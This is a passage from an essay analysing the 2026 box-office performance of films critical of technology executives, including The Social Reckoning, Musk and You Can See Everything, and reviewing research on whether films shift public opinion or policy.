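| *Musk* | 4 cinemas on 9 October, then 472 from 16 October | Under $1 million by 24 October | Fewer than 85,000 |
| *You Can See Everything* | About $15 million from 855 screens in its first weekend | $96.9 million by 3 December | 8 million |

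*The Social Reckoning* had by far the widest opening. Fortune's *The movie about a Facebook whistleblower who leaked incriminating details disappoints* (2026) put its production budget at around $30 million, before marketing. That weekend the horror film *Other Mommy*, made for about $19 million, took five times as much as *The Social Reckoning*. Films that open this weakly seldom earn more than three times their first-weekend takings, which here would be about $16 million. Cinemas keep roughly half of that, so Sony probably lost money on the cinema release unless the film did much better abroad.

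Opening-night audiences gave Aaron Sorkin's film a B- in CinemaScore's survey. That is a poor grade, because people who go on the first night tend to be enthusiasts. CinemaScore grades are a better guide to what people will tell their friends than to how many turn up at first, since *Other Mommy* got a D+ and still topped the weekend box office.

*The Social Network* opened to more than $22 million in 2010. Tickets cost less then, about $7.90 on average, so roughly 2.8 million people saw it in its first three days, six times as many as saw *The Social Reckoning*. IndieWire, quoted in Slashdot's *'The Social Reckoning' Bombs with $5.5 Million Opening* (2026), thought the new story lacked the old one's urgency and noted that it focused more on Frances Haugen than on Zuckerberg.

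*Musk* did much worse. It took $27,574 on its first day in four cinemas, according to *Musk (2026)* on the box-office site The Numbers. That was respectable for so few cinemas, but the film could not repeat it elsewhere. It ranked twentieth in the week it expanded, as The A.V. Club's *Alex Gibney's Musk documentary has already almost vanished from theaters* reported, and earned less than $1 million in two weeks. The only precise total, $588,478 by 25 October, comes from a source hostile to the film, a post on Musk's own network by an account called DogeDesigner. SmokingJoe (2026) copied the post to a conservative forum in *The Elon Musk hit piece is a box-office flop*. The figure is at least consistent with the other reports.

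Alex Gibney's *Musk* also had trouble advertising because Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok all refused its paid advertisements. They restored the advertisements after the refusals became public, and blamed errors in their moderation systems. According to the A.V. Club's *Bleeker Street explains why Musk left theaters so quickly*, this made suspicion of sabotage somewhat understandable. But there are more ordinary explanations for the flop. The film is almost four hours long, so cinemas can show it only a few times a day. It also expanded to more cinemas on the day *You Can See Everything* opened, and few people would sit through both in one weekend.

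*You Can See Everything* opened to $15 million, as Fuster (2026) reported in *'You Can See Everything' Earns Largest Doc Opening in 13 Years*. The A.V. Club's *A lot of people saw You Can See Everything this weekend* called it the best opening in 20 years for any film on fewer than 1,000 screens. A24 then tripled the number of screens, and the film took $19.5 million in its second weekend, when films usually lose about half their business.

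Over Halloween the Holmes film became the first documentary to top the North American box office since Michael Moore's *Fahrenheit 9/11* in 2004, according to Childress (2026), in *Weekend Box Office*. By 22 November it had passed $100 million worldwide. Among documentaries other than concert films, only *Fahrenheit 9/11* has earned more in North America, with $119.1 million. The Numbers' *Weekly Domestic Box Office Chart for November 27, 2026* (2026) shows the film still in 689 cinemas in its seventh week, though its takings had fallen by half from the week before.

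### From dollars to people

If the average ticket in 2026 cost about $12, the $96.9 million gross for *You Can See Everything* represents about 8.1 million tickets, enough for about 3 per cent of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States. The share would be 3.6 per cent at $10 a ticket and 2.6 per cent at $14. All three percentages are slightly too high, because the gross includes Canada and some people went twice.

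By the same calculation, about one adult in 600 saw *The Social Reckoning* on its opening weekend, and fewer than one in 3,000 saw *Musk*. In April, 47 per cent of American adults had an unfavourable view of Musk, so for every person who bought a ticket, well over a thousand who disliked him stayed away.

Cinemagoers are only part of a film's audience. Bleecker Street moved the home release of *Musk* forward from 24 November to 6 November, saying that advance orders were strong and that the film was one of only two unreleased titles in Apple's top 50. The distributor had an incentive to stress good news after the film flopped, but Siegler had also expected a film of that length to do better at home. HBO holds the American streaming rights, and The Contrarian reported that the film would reach HBO Max early in 2027. Many more people may watch it there than saw it in cinemas.

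### Why Holmes and not Zuckerberg?

The most popular of the three films was the one whose subject least fits the definition of a villain and holds no power over anyone's life. If people had gone to these films to see powerful executives condemned, *The Social Reckoning* and *Musk* should have done better. Three films are too few to prove anything about public taste, especially when they differ so much in length, reviews and publicity, but the results don't support the idea that hostility to technology companies sells tickets by itself.

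Monica Castillo called the film "something of a perfect fluke" in The A.V. Club's *You Can See Everything is making box office history*. She offered several other reasons for its success, none of which requires an opinion about Silicon Valley. People had followed the Theranos case in the news and in *The Dropout*. Nathan Fielder already had devoted fans, and the secrecy around the film made others curious. Castillo had seen Fielder and Holmes lookalike contests in New York and a drag act based on the pair, and some audiences stayed in the cinema afterwards to argue about the film.

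The film's success was also unusual for a documentary. The top documentary of 2025, *Becoming Led Zeppelin*, earned $16 million, and A24 closed its non-fiction division that year. Fuster (2026), in *'You Can See Everything' Helps Surge October Box Office 37%*, noted that three months earlier nobody outside A24 had known the film existed. Cinema owners had been counting on other releases to get them through the autumn.

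Widespread worry about AI was clearly not enough to fill cinemas for *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, the season's most direct predecessor. In the documentary, which opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026, Daniel Roher asks what kind of world AI will leave his child. Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever appear as themselves. Most critics liked it, but it took only $1.3 million, or a little over 100,000 tickets. This is a poor guide to how many people will see *Artificial*, which has famous actors and a Christmas release.

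### What happened to viewers of earlier films

The climate disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) prompted one of the best-known studies of a film's effect on opinion. In the weeks after it opened, Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies public attitudes to climate change, surveyed 529 American adults, 139 of whom had seen it. Among viewers, 83 per cent were somewhat or very worried about global warming, compared with 72 per cent of non-viewers. The difference persisted after he allowed for characteristics such as age and politics.

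The film probably accounts for at most those 11 points, because people who were already worried may have been keener to see it. Leiserowitz also estimated that only about a tenth of American adults went to see it. Even if the film caused the whole gap, it would have raised concern across the country by about one percentage point (11 points multiplied by 10 per cent), too little for an ordinary opinion poll to detect.

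*You Can See Everything* reached about 3 per cent of adults. An effect of the same size on its viewers would move national opinion by a third of a point. The same effect on the opening audience of *The Social Reckoning* would move it by about one-fiftieth of a point. A film seen by so few people would have to change their opinions enormously, or influence people who never saw it, to visibly move the polls.

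Thomas Lowe and colleagues found that the same film could also confuse people. They questioned around 300 cinema-goers in Norwich, England, some before a showing and some after. Those questioned afterwards were more worried about climate change and more eager to act, but they thought extreme events were less likely. They also had trouble telling the science from the fiction. Sorkin's film carries a similar risk, because it combines a real internal Facebook statistic with a timeline that he changed. A viewer who later learns that the dates are wrong may start to doubt the statistic too.

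Films can change people's behaviour as well as the opinions they report. The economist Grant Jacobsen examined sales of voluntary carbon offsets, payments people make to cancel out their emissions, around the release of Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* in 2006. In the two months after it opened, purchases rose by 50 per cent in places within ten miles of a cinema showing it, relative to places farther away. This is stronger evidence than a survey because it records money spent. But Jacobsen found little sign that the same people bought offsets again a year later.

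Even a film with an enormous audience may not change people's opinions. About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, on 20 November 1983. Politicians and commentators had argued for weeks about whether it would turn the country against nuclear weapons. The political scientist William Adams and colleagues surveyed people by telephone just before and after the broadcast and found very little change in views on arms policy. Most viewers already thought nuclear war would be terrible, so they had little to learn from the film.

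Michelle Pautz, of the University of Dayton, found larger changes when she questioned a small group of viewers before and after they saw *Argo* or *Zero Dark Thirty*, two 2012 thrillers about American intelligence officers. On various questions about government, between a fifth and a quarter of them changed their answer, usually to a more favourable one. This may be partly because the film was fresh in their minds. The study is still relevant because both films, and reportedly *Artificial*, hold a viewer's attention with an exciting story about an institution instead of an argument about it.

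Kurt Braddock and James Price Dillard combined dozens of experiments on stories of all kinds, including written ones, and found an average correlation of 0.19 between exposure to a story and attitudes in line with it. This means the average person who has read or watched a story ends up closer to its point of view than about 65 per cent of people who have not. If stories had no effect, that figure would be 50 per cent. The effect is modest, and researchers often measure it minutes after the story ends.

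Fewer studies have looked at AI on screen. In 2018 Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter reported on an American survey experiment about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. People who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to such weapons. The films may have alarmed them, but people who already distrust robots may also enjoy such films more. The finding may not apply to *Artificial*, because killer robots are an imaginary danger to most viewers, while the film is about a living man whose product they may have on their phones.

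The simplest way to test whether *Artificial* changes minds would be to randomly assign several hundred people to watch either it or an unrelated drama, then ask both groups about Altman, OpenAI and regulation the next day and again three months later. Random assignment is needed because people who choose to see the film may already hold different views from those who don't. Altman would suit such a test because so many Americans had no opinion of him in April.

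### Who chooses to watch

People tend to choose films and news that agree with what they already think, which researchers call selective exposure. This limits what a political film can achieve, because the people whose minds it might change are the least likely to see it. It also makes comparisons between viewers and non-viewers misleading, because the two groups already held different views before the film.

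*Fahrenheit 9/11*, which attacked President George W. Bush in the year he was re-elected, shows both problems. The communication scholar Natalie Jomini Stroud found in a large survey from the 2004 campaign that people who already disliked Bush were more likely to see it. To separate the film's effect from its audience's prior opinions, she compared people who had seen it with people who said they intended to, and those who had seen it were more negative about Bush. The film therefore seems to have hardened the views of people who were already against him.

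Meredith Blake asked in The Contrarian whether anyone who did not already despise these executives would go to see the films. The box-office figures suggest that even people who despised the executives mostly stayed at home. One of Blake's readers commented that she would happily see *The Uprising* but would never watch anything about Musk or the other "stunted tech bros". People who dislike an executive may avoid a film that criticises him, particularly if they already see him in the news every day.

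*You Can See Everything* is the film most likely to have escaped selective exposure, because Holmes does not divide people by party and many viewers came for Fielder. It also attracted young adults, who have had less time to form settled opinions of business leaders. In Britain, the cinema chain Cineworld reported that buyers under 35 accounted for about two-thirds of advance sales, according to Inquisitr's *'You Can See Everything' takes Elizabeth Holmes story past $100 million* (2026). But the film is about one convicted fraudster and how hard it is to know when she is sincere, so it would probably do little to shape their views on how governments should regulate AI.

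### Influence without a large audience

A film that few people see can still matter if it reaches the right people or gives others something to use. The best-studied example is *Gasland*, a 2010 documentary about the gas-drilling method known as fracking. Hardly anyone saw it in a cinema, but HBO broadcast it and activists organised local screenings. Ion Bogdan Vasi and colleagues, who studied the period from 2010 to 2013, found that online searches, social media discussion and newspaper coverage of fracking all rose around the film's broadcast and its Oscar nomination. In the states above the Marcellus Shale, a gas-bearing rock formation in the eastern United States, protests were more likely in towns after a local screening, and places with protests were more likely to ban or suspend drilling.

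Activists may have held screenings of *Gasland* where opposition was already growing, so the film cannot be credited with the whole effect. It also had an advantage over *Musk* because residents who saw it could go to the next meeting of a town council with the power to refuse permission for a gas well, while viewers of *Musk* have no council to lobby and no single decision to oppose.

*Blackfish* (2013), about captive killer whales at the SeaWorld theme parks, earned only about $2 million in cinemas before CNN showed it. A California legislator then proposed a ban on killer whale shows. In August 2014 SeaWorld admitted that publicity about the bill had hurt attendance, and its shares lost a third of their value in a day. Two years later the company stopped breeding the whales. SeaWorld was unusually vulnerable, however, because families can easily go somewhere else for a day out, while people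 who leave Facebook lose touch with those who remain on it.

*The Day After* may have influenced nuclear policy through one viewer, Ronald Reagan. He watched it at Camp David before its broadcast and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles, and some writers give the film part of the credit. But Reagan already hated the idea of nuclear war, and a NATO exercise had alarmed Soviet leaders the same autumn he saw the film. At most, we can safely say that the film strengthened a feeling he already had.

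*The Social Reckoning* would be the most useful of the four to lawmakers, because it comes with documents they can quote and a whistleblower who has already testified before Congress. *Musk* opened nationwide less than three weeks before the midterm elections on 3 November, but it had left most cinemas by late October, and its home release came three days after the vote. If Gibney hoped to influence the result, he had to do it mainly through press coverage of the film.

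Press coverage reaches far more people than a documentary does. By Leiserowitz's count, *The Day After Tomorrow* generated more than ten times as much news coverage as the United Nations climate panel's 2001 report. Musk supplied much of the publicity for the film about him. He called Gibney an "idiot" and a "horrible human", according to ABC News' *Alex Gibney's 'Musk' has already gotten under Elon Musk's skin* (2026). The social networks also made news by refusing to run the film's advertisements. Readers of such articles learn that a critical film exists and that Musk hates it, but very little about Gibney's evidence.

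The companies' employees may be a more important audience. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for a small number of researchers who can easily find work elsewhere, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff showed they could force a change of leadership by threatening to leave. If *Artificial* led a few dozen of these people to ask harder questions about safety, or to decline a job, that could matter more than a small shift in a national poll. But they know Altman or people who have worked with him, so the film is unlikely to be their main source of information about him.

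Films can also attract people to the industry they criticize. The New York Times reported in 2011 that American universities were seeing new enthusiasm for computer science, and some of the people it interviewed gave part of the credit to *The Social Network*, which Sorkin had intended as a warning.

### The case against any effect

Blake's main evidence that such films change nothing is Zuckerberg's fortune, which has grown from about $4 billion when *The Social Network* came out to more than $200 billion now. She adds that Rupert Murdoch has survived decades of hostile portrayals, and that *Citizen Kane*, whose main character resembles the newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst, did not damage Hearst while he was alive. She treats Holmes as the exception, but a Wall Street Journal investigation helped bring Holmes down years before Fielder began filming.

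These examples show that a film rarely makes a rich man lose his money or his company. They are weaker evidence about whether it changes what people think of him. Zuckerberg is rich because advertisers pay to reach Facebook's and Instagram's users, and someone can think badly of him while using both every day. By early 2025 two-thirds of Americans viewed him unfavourably. Nobody can know how much The Social Network (2010) contributed to that, but the Facebook Files and the 2016 election probably had far more to do with it.

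A more serious objection is that a film could strengthen the men it criticises if audiences admire them. Sorkin has said that Jesse Eisenberg got tired of young people in airports asking him to sign copies of the arrogant business card that Zuckerberg carries in *The Social Network*. Those fans had understood that the character was rude and disloyal, and they liked him for it, or at least thought his success made up for it. Andrew Garfield's Altman could attract similar fans, since reviewers found the character charming even as they condemned him.

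Siegler expected the opposite in October. He thought people who were already uneasy about the technology industry would probably hate it after these films, but only if the films were hits. So far only the Holmes film has been one. Even if his prediction came true, the films would have deepened an existing opinion, much as *Fahrenheit 9/11* did.

### Could the films backfire?

Chow raised the possibility that the films would hurt Hollywood instead of the AI industry. Viewers might resent being lectured and come to sympathise with the executives. A flop that critics loved could also hurt Hollywood by confirming the views of people who already think it is out of touch. Toto (2026), in *Hollywood Math Shines Again With 'Musk' Doc Dud*, written for the conservative site Hot Air, contrasted the failure of *Musk* with the praise and publicity it had received.

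Research gives some reason to doubt that a backlash would change many minds. In experiments on more than 10,000 people, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter corrected politicians' false statements on 52 topics and found no case of a correction reliably making people believe the falsehood more strongly. A correction is much shorter and less emotional than a film, but if backlash were common among people who hear an unwelcome message, Wood and Porter should have found some. The people most likely to be annoyed by *Musk* also never saw it, and their irritation came from hearing that it existed.

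Commercial backlash is the more immediate danger. A producer who wants to make another drama about a serving technology executive now has to explain why it would do better than *The Social Reckoning*, which had a famous writer, a well-known predecessor and a wide release. Studios that already have business reasons to avoid offending AI companies can cite its $5.5 million opening when they turn such films down, without mentioning those reasons. *You Can See Everything* is evidence that such films can succeed, but it is hard to copy because few executives would let a director move in with them. *You Can See Everything Is Hitting Box Office Milestones* (Scott, 2026) also noted that its earnings were nowhere near those of the concert documentary *Michael Jackson's This Is It*.
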